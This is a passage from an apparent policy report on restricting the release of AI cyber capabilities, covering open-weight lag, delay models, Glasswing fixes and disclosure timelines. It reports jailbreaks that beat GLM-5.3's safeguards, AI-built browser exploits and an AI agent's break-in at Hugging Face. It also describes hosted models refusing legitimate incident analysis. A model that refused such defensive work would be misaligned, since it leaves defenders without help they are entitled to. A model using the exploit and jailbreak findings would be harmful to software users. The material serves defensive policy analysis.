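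The government thus committed itself to an end date but made the exact timing depend on a replacement: regional denial, the ability to block the civilian signal in a war zone while it works elsewhere. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), Assistant Secretary of Defense Arthur Money said that the United States would not have stopped degrading the signal before it could do this. He said, as an example, that it might block the signal in the Balkans without affecting a user in Berlin or Athens, but he refused to explain how.

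Money had asked the military's joint staff in December 1998 to plan for ending the practice. Working groups from the armed services and the intelligence agencies studied the question for 14 months. In February 2000, shortly after the final test of regional denial, they reported that the degrading could stop. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, agreed that the effect on national security would be minimal. Clinton approved the change on 28 April, and the Air Force sent the command to the satellites on the night of 1 May, six years before the deadline. The typical civilian error fell from about 100 metres to between 10 and 20 metres. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) gave the example of an emergency team that could now tell which side of a highway to go to.

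In a declassified memo to Clinton three days before the briefing, his advisers wrote that they also hoped to discourage Europe from developing Galileo, its rival to GPS (Clinton Presidential Library, 2026). At the briefing, however, a Commerce Department official said that foreign navigation systems were "not really a driver" of the decision. The decision did not stop Europe from building Galileo. If degrading the GPS signal had encouraged European governments to want their own system, ending the practice in 2000 was too late to change their minds.

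The same memo quotes the Defense Secretary's judgement that degrading the signal had "minimal military utility". The long military review is reassuring, since the department responsible for the risk proposed the change itself. But the Secretary's full recommendation is still almost entirely secret, so outsiders can't check the test results on how well regional denial worked.

Clinton also ordered the Defense Department to do nothing that would prevent it from degrading the GPS signal again. Because the degrading could resume, Aviation Today reported, makers of aviation equipment would have to keep complex software for correcting the deliberate errors and test it without a degraded signal. In September 2007, after seven years without using the option, the government gave it up by deciding to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal.

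### What could be taken back

| Release | What the government could still stop | What it could not take back |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor and reprocessing science | New equipment, materials and training | The published papers, and what people had learned |
| The CIRUS reactor | Further supplies and cooperation | The reactor and its plutonium |
| Communications satellites | Future sales and launches abroad | Whatever China learned from the launch reviews |
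| The full civilian GPS signal | The signal itself, everywhere or in one region | Positions that users had already recorded |

GPS was the easiest to reverse because users need the signal every time they use it. Hardware buyers still depend on the supplier for spare parts, fuel or the next order, but someone who has read the Geneva papers or downloaded model weights no longer needs the supplier. One deal can also include both hardware and knowledge. Selling a satellite is a hardware export, but any lasting harm came from conversations about a solder joint.

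A policy can be hard to reverse even when reversing it requires only a change of law. Congress tightened the satellite rules within months of a scandal but took fifteen years to loosen them, and customers who had gone to European suppliers did not have to return when the law changed. The 1996 GPS policy avoided such a delay by requiring a decision every year, which gave officials who favoured release a date by which they had to be given an answer.

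The GPS decision also went well because the military had a new protection working before it gave up the old one. Canada and the United States did the reverse with CIRUS, supplying the reactor first and agreeing on proper inspections with other suppliers only after the test. We shouldn't expect every release to go as smoothly as GPS, because one government owned all the satellites and could test regional denial in advance. Nobody could have tested a way to make a published reprocessing method harmless. Where no replacement protection is possible, officials rely entirely on their forecast of who will use the knowledge and for what.

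## Define the capability and find out whom the restriction still delays

Forecasting who will misuse an AI capability requires a precise description of it. Export officials could not tell from a computer's MTOPS rating whether a cluster could do the same job. An AI release decision should therefore begin with a specification that testers can apply to any model or tool. Decision-makers should then ask how long each group of people would wait for one that meets it.

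### What a specification must contain

A usable specification states the task, the user's skill, the cost and the success rate. Take the ability to find and exploit flaws in maintained software, meaning programs whose makers still fix reported bugs. One version could be:

- Task: in the current release of a widely used program, find a flaw that its makers don't know about, and build an exploit that runs the attacker's code on the victim's machine.
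- User: a programmer with no security training.
- Cost: at most $1,000 of computing per target.
- Success rate: at least half of all attempts.

The numbers are only examples, but every line affects which models qualify.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities and that an attacker needs both, so the choice of task matters. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures only exploitation. It gives the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, along with their fixes, and awards points for progress towards a full takeover. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that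 K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the 24 percent scored by GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model. The most capable models achieved a full takeover on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, but K3 did not achieve any, so it would score zero under the specification above.

A Firefox experiment came closer. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attacked six recent releases of the browser. For about $1,000 of computing, it built a website that could read the files of any Firefox user who visited. The software was maintained and the price was within the limit. However, GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but not yet sent to users, so it did not have to find an unknown flaw. A release committee that is mainly worried about attacks in the days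 before an update arrives should define the task that way, and GLM-5.3 would probably pass.

A specification can borrow AISI's scale for skill, which sorts test tasks by the experience a person would need to do them, from that of a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, to that of an expert with more than ten years in security. The scale measures how hard a task is rather than how much the model's user must know. Researchers who know how to set up and direct a model may get more from it than a beginner would, so any claim about what beginners can do with the model needs to be tested with beginners.

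Success rates can change whom the restriction still delays. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company, in one of ten attempts, while the best models completed it in six or seven. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, attributes the remaining gap less to missing security knowledge than to weaker reliability and efficiency over long operations. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may not mind a low success rate. If a run costs $50 and one in ten works, a success costs $500 on average. But if the network has alert defenders, the nine failures could reveal the attacker.

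Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is convenient because it is a single number, like MTOPS, but it does not show what the developer trained the model to do. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Size has the same weakness. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) used a definition that combined a minimum of tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights) with high performance at dangerous tasks. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far above that minimum, and still failed to take over the browser component. A model's name is no better as a proxy, because OpenAI's general and specially trained versions of GPT-5.6 behaved so differently on the same offensive requests.

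### Who has another route

A restriction on one model delays only people who have no other route to an adequate version of the same capability. The table gives a rough judgement of which routes are open to whom.

| Route | Sophisticated adversary | Opportunistic misuser | Excluded defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's hosted model | Yes, with false identities if necessary | If simple tricks beat the safeguards | For work the safeguards allow |
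| Open weights | Yes | Yes, if the model is cheap to run | Yes, with hardware and permission |
| Stolen weights | Possibly | Only if the thief passes them on | No |
| Distillation | Yes | Only by using the resulting model | Rarely, as providers try to block it |
| Access bought through intermediaries | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely, for legal reasons |
| Non-AI tools and human experts | Yes | Seldom | If they can pay |

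Sophisticated adversaries can try all of these routes at once. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release strong systems with open weights. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Even if the allegation is wrong, it shows that officials take this route seriously. Older methods also work, since researchers without such models can already find many of the bugs that Mythos finds, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

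Opportunistic misusers depend on cheap, easy routes to a capability, and their options improved during 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as comparable American models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers found something similar in GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks.

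Defenders outside the vetted programmes have fewer ways to get a restricted capability than a spy agency does, because they have to obey the law and usually have a limited budget. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. GLM-5.2 was an adequate substitute for reconstructing a break-in, but it may not be adequate for finding unknown flaws, so defenders' tasks need to be specified separately. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai gains customers if people accept this argument,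 but the Hugging Face case supports it.

### How much a release adds for each group

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple model for comparing the groups. Suppose a group finds a substitute at a constant rate of *r* per year, so that its average wait is 1/*r* years. The probability that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Let *q* be how useful the capability is to the group. Under restriction, the group's expected capability at time *t* is *q*(1 − e^(−*rt*)). Immediate release gives it the full *q*, so the release adds

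*q* × e^(−*rt*).

The rates of independent routes add up. If an adversary would wait an average of one year for a suitable open model and two years to steal one, the rates are 1 and 0.5 per year. The combined rate is 1.5 per year, which gives an average wait of eight months.

As an example, suppose that *q* is 1 for everybody, that sophisticated adversaries wait 5.5 months on average and excluded defenders two years, and that opportunistic misusers never find a substitute. These waits are illustrative, not measured.

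| Group | Rate per year | Added at 3 months | Added at 1 year | Added at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 2.18 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Excluded defenders | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Opportunistic misusers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At one year, release adds over five times as much for defenders as for sophisticated adversaries. This is the best argument against a long restriction, because most adversaries would have had the capability by then anyway. But the misusers gain the most. If a unit of capability does as much harm with either hostile group as it prevents with defenders, release does more harm (1.11) than it prevents (0.61). With the adversaries' weight unchanged, release prevents more harm than it does only if a misuser's unit does less than about half that much harm. Commey also subtracts a penalty for irreversible losses, such as those from published weights.

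The one-year figures also leave out gains made during the year. An adversary who would have found a substitute in month eleven counts as gaining nothing at month twelve, though release would have given it eleven more months to break into systems. Over the first year, release gives sophisticated adversaries an average of 4.9 extra months of use, defenders 9.4 and misusers 12. The adversaries therefore gain about half as much as the defenders, compared with a fifth at month twelve. This is probably the better measure for hacking, because data theft can't be undone.

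Commey gives two counterexamples to the idea that release always helps defenders more. In the first, adversaries wait five years on average for a substitute and defenders wait only eight months, perhaps because most defenders already have vetted access. Release then adds 0.82 for adversaries at one year and 0.22 for defenders. In the second, adversaries wait six months on average and defenders two years, but the capability is five times as useful to adversaries. Release then adds 0.68 for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders. Such a gap in usefulness could arise with exploits, because an exploit can work the day it is finished, while a patch protects nobody until people install it. In the worked example, release would add more for adversaries than for defenders at one year if the capability were more than 5.4 times as useful to adversaries.

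The formula also assumes that the groups' waits are independent, but when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, everyone able to run it gained a possible substitute on the same day, including misusers whose rate the example sets to zero. Commey acknowledges that the formula excludes such common shocks. It also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, whereas Kimi K3 was good at the early stages of an exploit and failed at the last stage. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which waits a reviewer needs to know than for reaching a verdict.

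### How far open-weight models lag behind

Nobody has measured the waits themselves, but testers regularly measure the open-weight lag, the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

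AISI used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a smaller set of cyber ranges. The short tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a website, while the ranges require the model to plan and carry out a long attack. GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because there were fewer ranges, but the ranges are closer to what an attacker has to do. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

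Later tests found gaps of a similar length, although the models had become much stronger.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Matched the closed frontier of | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | November 2025 | under 7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | December 2025 | about 6 months |
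| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | June 2026 | about 4 months |

The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights only in November, so the lag was about five months for anyone who needed to download them. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range.

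The lag depends on the task as well as the date. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and Axios reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5, released two months earlier. On Barry's broader index, the same model was six to seven months behind. A committee that relied on CyberGym alone could conclude that the restriction no longer delayed anyone.

Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI used advertised prices to estimate the cost of a long run on a cyber range, which uses 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process). The run would cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones, so the lower price may only buy a failed attempt. But on short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An opportunistic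 misuser who needs only the easier skills can therefore get them for very little money. The estimates exclude labour, and AISI did not run the open models through the companies whose prices it used.

These figures do not apply to biology, and AISI warns against using them that way. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether its answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, which is evidence of weaker safeguards, not of greater ability. On a general test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview 92.9, a difference within the margin of error, which suggests the gap in textbook knowledge is small. Such a test can't show whether a model could help someone through laboratory work, which a biology specification would have to cover.

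### Why the lag is not a waiting time

The 5.5 months in the worked example is the midpoint of AISI's range of four to seven months. Using the lag this way is convenient, but the resulting estimate can be too high or too low.

An adversary may wait less time than the lag, because it doesn't need an open model if it steals the weights, buys access through an intermediary or already has good tools of its own. A thief could even obtain a model before its developer announces it.

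Others may wait longer, because not everyone can run a model once its weights are published. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI processors for running Kimi K3. A government can arrange that, but a small hospital's security team probably cannot, so it would need a hosting company to offer the model cheaply. Even with access to the model, an attacker still has to choose a target and get the exploit to it.

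The lag can also be measured only after an open model has caught up. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the usual method is to pick a score and measure the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. This gave a lag of 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. The method is slightly biased, because the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass early by luck, which makes the lag look longer.

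In July, AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's large jump in April. Within five months of that jump, Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3 as similarly strong at building exploits. The estimate therefore held once, for a jump that Epoch AI put about seven months ahead of the trend. It could still fail for GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved a hardened network that no open-weight model is known to have solved. All three groups may still be waiting for that level of ability.

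### Marginal risk and its ratchet

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing substitutes allow. NTIA used this standard in 2024 so that restrictions on open models would not be unduly stricter than those on other technologies posing a similar risk. It also advised the government to track the lag between closed and open models. Marginal risk resembles the floor in US export controls on computers, but it has to be assessed separately for each group.

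As with foreign availability, a finding that a state adversary already has a substitute shows only that the restriction no longer delays that state. In that case, Commey considers release worthwhile only if its benefits, including the protection from defenders' use, outweigh the harm from new misusers and the lasting losses combined.

Some critics think the added harm is small even for the other groups. Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have accelerated existing trends without causing a disaster. GLM-5.3 had reached that level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of change. Lambert (2026) largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious flaws became public in October, but admitted to being nervous about it.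 He is right that an exploit is only one step in an attack. But GLM-5.3 arrived after selected defenders had spent almost five months finding and fixing flaws with Mythos Preview, so we can infer little from its release about what would have happened in April.

Marginal risk has a weakness as a standard even when every estimate is correct, because each developer can use the previous release as the baseline. Suppose one developer publishes a model and ten others follow in turn, each with a model 5 percent more capable than the last. A standard that always accepts a 5 percent increase would allow every release, even though the final model is 63 percent more capable than the first.

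Something like this may already be happening. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got to step 11 of 32 on average in June, and Kimi K3 got to step 17 in July. By November, the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on harder ranges, were public. Each model looks like ordinary progress over its predecessor, but together they took open-weight models from stalling a third of the way through a weakly defended network to the level of the best closed models of June 2026.

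Forecasts can contribute to the same process. A developer may argue that a rival will publish an equivalent model within months, and the rival may say the same about the developer. If both publish for that reason, both predictions come true, though both might have been wrong if the developers had waited.

Marginal risk is still a strong basis for any single decision. If people can already download an equivalent model, withholding a new one does not remove the existing one, and defenders lose whatever the new model would have done for them. The ratchet is a reason to add a second comparison while keeping the first. A reviewer can measure a model against today's substitutes to see what this release changes, and against a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of January 2026, to see how much the whole series of releases has changed.

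The reviewer should also count something as a substitute only if it already exists, meets the same specification and is accessible to the group in question. A rival's hosted model with working safeguards is a weak reason to publish weights, because the rival can still withdraw that model.

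## Check whether defenders have used the time

A restriction can delay attackers for months and still protect nobody if the systems they want to attack are as vulnerable at the end of the delay as at the start. Whether that makes the restriction a failure depends on its purpose, which people who work on AI policy disagree about.

### Lasting barrier or borrowed time

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, want nonproliferation, which means keeping AI that could enable catastrophic attacks away from malicious actors indefinitely. Under their plan, as Toner describes it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, governments would track advanced chips, developers would lock down the weights of dangerous models, and safeguards would make the models less useful to attackers.

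Toner, a policy researcher, thinks such a barrier cannot last, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. A government can track the few companies that train the largest models, but somebody who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough, and more people can afford one every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it.

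She proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a capability earlier, for instance with trials of how much a model helps novices make a bioweapon. Unlike delaying release, forecasting does not deprive legitimate users of anything.

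Toner does not expect adaptation to keep up if progress is very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years. The buffer could also vanish if somebody found a technique that made already public models much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is less confident that adaptation would work against harm from the AI systems themselves, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. A restriction imposed to prevent that kind of harm needs different exit conditions, since patching a power grid doesn't show that a model will stay under control.

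The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put still more weight on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo it. Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed human searchers for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the software being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. Teenagers brought down major websites before defences caught up, and schools and hospitals are poorly defended now. They also accept that a short delay can help defenders.

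They say governments neglect resilience because so many agencies and legislators have to cooperate on it. This weakens their case somewhat, since governments may not build resilience even if it is the better policy. Lifting a restriction on the assumption that they will could be premature. But this doesn't make lasting nonproliferation workable, at least for hacking, where open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by four to seven months. Restricting hacking capabilities can give defenders some time, and its value depends largely on how they use it.

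### The odds of a head start

Commey calculates the probability that a defender-first window works, meaning that a defence is in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

Suppose defenders deploy a protection at a rate of *m* per year, so that deployment takes 1/*m* years on average. Adversaries find a substitute at a rate of *s* per year, and the window lasts *T* years. The probability density for deployment at time *t* is *m*e^(−*mt*), and the probability that the adversary still has no substitute at that time is e^(−*st*). Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to *T* gives

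*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*T*)).

The first factor is the probability that the defender would finish before the adversary if the window never closed. The second is the probability that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

With the illustrative rate of 2.18 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of 5.5 months, the results are:

| Average time to deploy | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No public release |
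|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 months | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 12 months | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

For a defender who needs three months on average to deploy a fix, extending a six-month window forever raises the probability of deploying in time only from 0.62 to 0.65, because the adversary will probably have found a substitute within six months. Cutting the average deployment time to one month raises it to 0.85. So once a window has lasted about as long as adversaries need to catch up, money spent on faster patching does more good than further delay.

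The result is different for opportunistic misusers who have no substitute. If *s* is zero, a defender who needs twelve months on average has a 0.39 probability of finishing within a six-month window and a 0.63 probability of finishing within a year. A longer window is therefore more useful against these misusers, as long as no developer publishes equivalent weights in the meantime.

The formula describes one representative deployment. Commey notes that it leaves out fixes that don't work, uneven rollout and leaks from the selected defenders. It also assigns no value to a defence that arrives a week after the adversary's substitute, although that defence could still prevent most of the attacks.

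### A game about the length of the window

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond to it, to study how long a developer should keep a new model from attackers. The developer moves first and chooses how many weeks the defender will have the new model while the attacker has only the previous one. It can also release the new model to both at once or to neither.

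The attacker and the defender then compete over a few software flaws, and each can take one step a week. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users install gradually. The attacker must find the flaw, or work it out from the shipped fix, and build an exploit. For most steps, the chance of success depends on the model, and an attack does less damage as more users install the fix.

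At the paper's average success rates, if both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker working independently needs about 7 weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a fix. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs nearly 12 weeks, so the defender ships first on average.

Landolt and colleagues found that giving both attackers and defenders better models, from GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview, raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changed the defender's total losses. For Mythos Preview, the best policy in their main case was to give defenders access 24 weeks before the public. Compared with immediate public release, this brought the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27 and cut the defender's losses by about a quarter. They repeated the calculation with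 randomly varied success rates for four successive releases, and giving defenders some period of early access was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws.

The general result is plausible, but several assumptions make the 24 weeks unreliable:

- The attacker cannot get the new model, or an equivalent, before the window ends. At the illustrative rate of 2.18 per year, a sophisticated adversary would have a 63 percent chance of finding a substitute within 24 weeks.
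- One defender represents everybody, so nobody loses protection by being outside the selected group.
- The success rates are estimates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and derive the rates from benchmark results.
- The cost of delay is a guess, chosen from the range in which a window of intermediate length is best. The length also depends on the number of flaws. With one flaw instead of two, the best window was about 12 weeks.
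- Users finish installing a fix in nine weeks. This figure comes from an industry average of 63 days to remediate a flaw, but if 63 days is the average, many users take longer.

Two other simplifications work in opposite directions. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can, but the attacker cares only about damage and ignores its own costs. Landolt and colleagues say that the game identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration. Their sensitivity test may be more useful than the 24-week figure. In that test, how quickly defenders write and test fixes affected the success of attacks more than any other ability in the game, including the attacker's ability to build exploits.

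### What defenders have fixed

Mozilla is the best-known success. According to Landolt and colleagues, it used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. Mozilla was unusually well placed because it controls the code, employs people to fix it, and can send updates to most users automatically.

Other software depends on volunteers, and there the record of Project Glasswing is much weaker. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of it:

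| Entries in the ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Details public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

Anthropic recorded almost 12,000 new findings and 15 new fixes in eight weeks. In the same count, which Poireault (2026) covers in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, about 4 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers were marked as fixed, and the other 4,866 had no recorded fix.

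The security firm VulnCheck calls this a failure, but the ledger probably makes the programme look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits the flaws, possibly many, that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, though this figure too counts flaws found rather than fixed. The ledger also seems to lag, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

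A later tally is somewhat better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published on 30 November, reports 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or 12 percent. The increase from 217 may partly reflect earlier patches that were recorded late. By contrast, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to the same article. These may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic also did not have to wait for anyone else to fix them.

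Most findings had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October its models had produced over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had been able to review about 6,000. The company therefore began sending unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). Maintainers then have to check these reports themselves. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine.

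Giving more people access to the model would not necessarily solve this problem. If they only looked for flaws, the queue would get longer. They would also need to use the model to confirm reports and to write and test fixes, and maintainers would still have to decide what to accept.

None of these figures measures how many computers run the repaired software. The closest available indication is the 63-day industry average, which comes from a 2025 report that predates Glasswing. Until users install the fixes, a count of patches written overstates defenders' progress.

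### Less time to keep a flaw secret

Defenders also have less time to fix each flaw than they used to. Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the maintainer privately and publish it after a deadline, often 90 days. This works if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says this is no longer a safe assumption, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. From January 2027 the company will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. The rise in duplicates in its ledger fits this explanation, though some could be flaws that Anthropic reported twice.

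A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to act, and Anthropic says it will supply a patch or workaround where it can. But if a maintainer still misses the deadline, users may be left exposed to a publicly known flaw. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, instead of 45. If users take about 63 days to remediate a flaw, many will still be vulnerable when those details are published.

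The US government has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run jointly with companies, to speed up the earlier steps. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026. Gold Eagle receives flaws found with the help of AI, verifies and ranks them, and passes them to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement said intake and ranking had begun but gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws. Gold Eagle therefore shows that a channel for passing on flaws exists, but there is not yet evidence that it protects anyone.

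Two years earlier, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) had proposed a similar clearinghouse in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, but for reports of what new models can do. These reports could warn defenders before anyone has used a model to find a particular flaw, which would lengthen Toner's buffer by starting it earlier. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted the government to name in advance which agency would act on each type of report, since reports cannot lead to fixes if the recipients don't know who is responsible for acting on them.

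### Withholding a discovery while systems migrate

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are restricting access to the findings. They have not published which algorithms are affected, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. They have tightened security around their most capable models and are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help people develop cryptographic attacks.

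The secrecy gives organisations time to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for these methods, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner. Three days before the announcement, eight large technology companies backed the US government's call for a faster move, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

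Withholding is easier to justify here than for most software flaws. A maintainer has to know about a flaw to fix it, but an organisation can install the new cryptography without learning how to break the old. The replacement already exists, as it did when the US military stopped degrading GPS. But secrecy also means that an organisation with hundreds of systems cannot tell which to move first, and that outsiders cannot check the companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat.

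The secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they point out that other countries also have research labs. Those labs can now learn from the companies' announcement that there is something to look for. Saying nothing would have avoided that hint, but it would also have given everyone else less reason to hurry. If the weaknesses let an attacker read encrypted traffic, migration will not protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

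The statement sets no condition for publishing the methods. A sensible one would be based on the share of important systems that no longer accept the vulnerable algorithms. Counting the systems that support the new algorithms would not be enough, because a system can support them and still accept the old ones, as web servers long did with export-grade encryption.

### Why biology needs longer

A browser maker can send a fix to millions of computers within days. Protection against a new disease takes much longer. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the world took more than another year. Governments have to buy, store and replace protective equipment. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen, but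 a customer they refuse may find a supplier that doesn't.

Suppose that a biological defence takes five years on average to build, and that adversaries take two on average to find a substitute for the restricted model. With a six-month defender-first window, the defence has only an 8% chance of coming first. Even if the window never ended, the chance would be 29%. These waits are made up, but no window, however long, makes a defence likely to come first if it takes much longer to build than a substitute takes to find.

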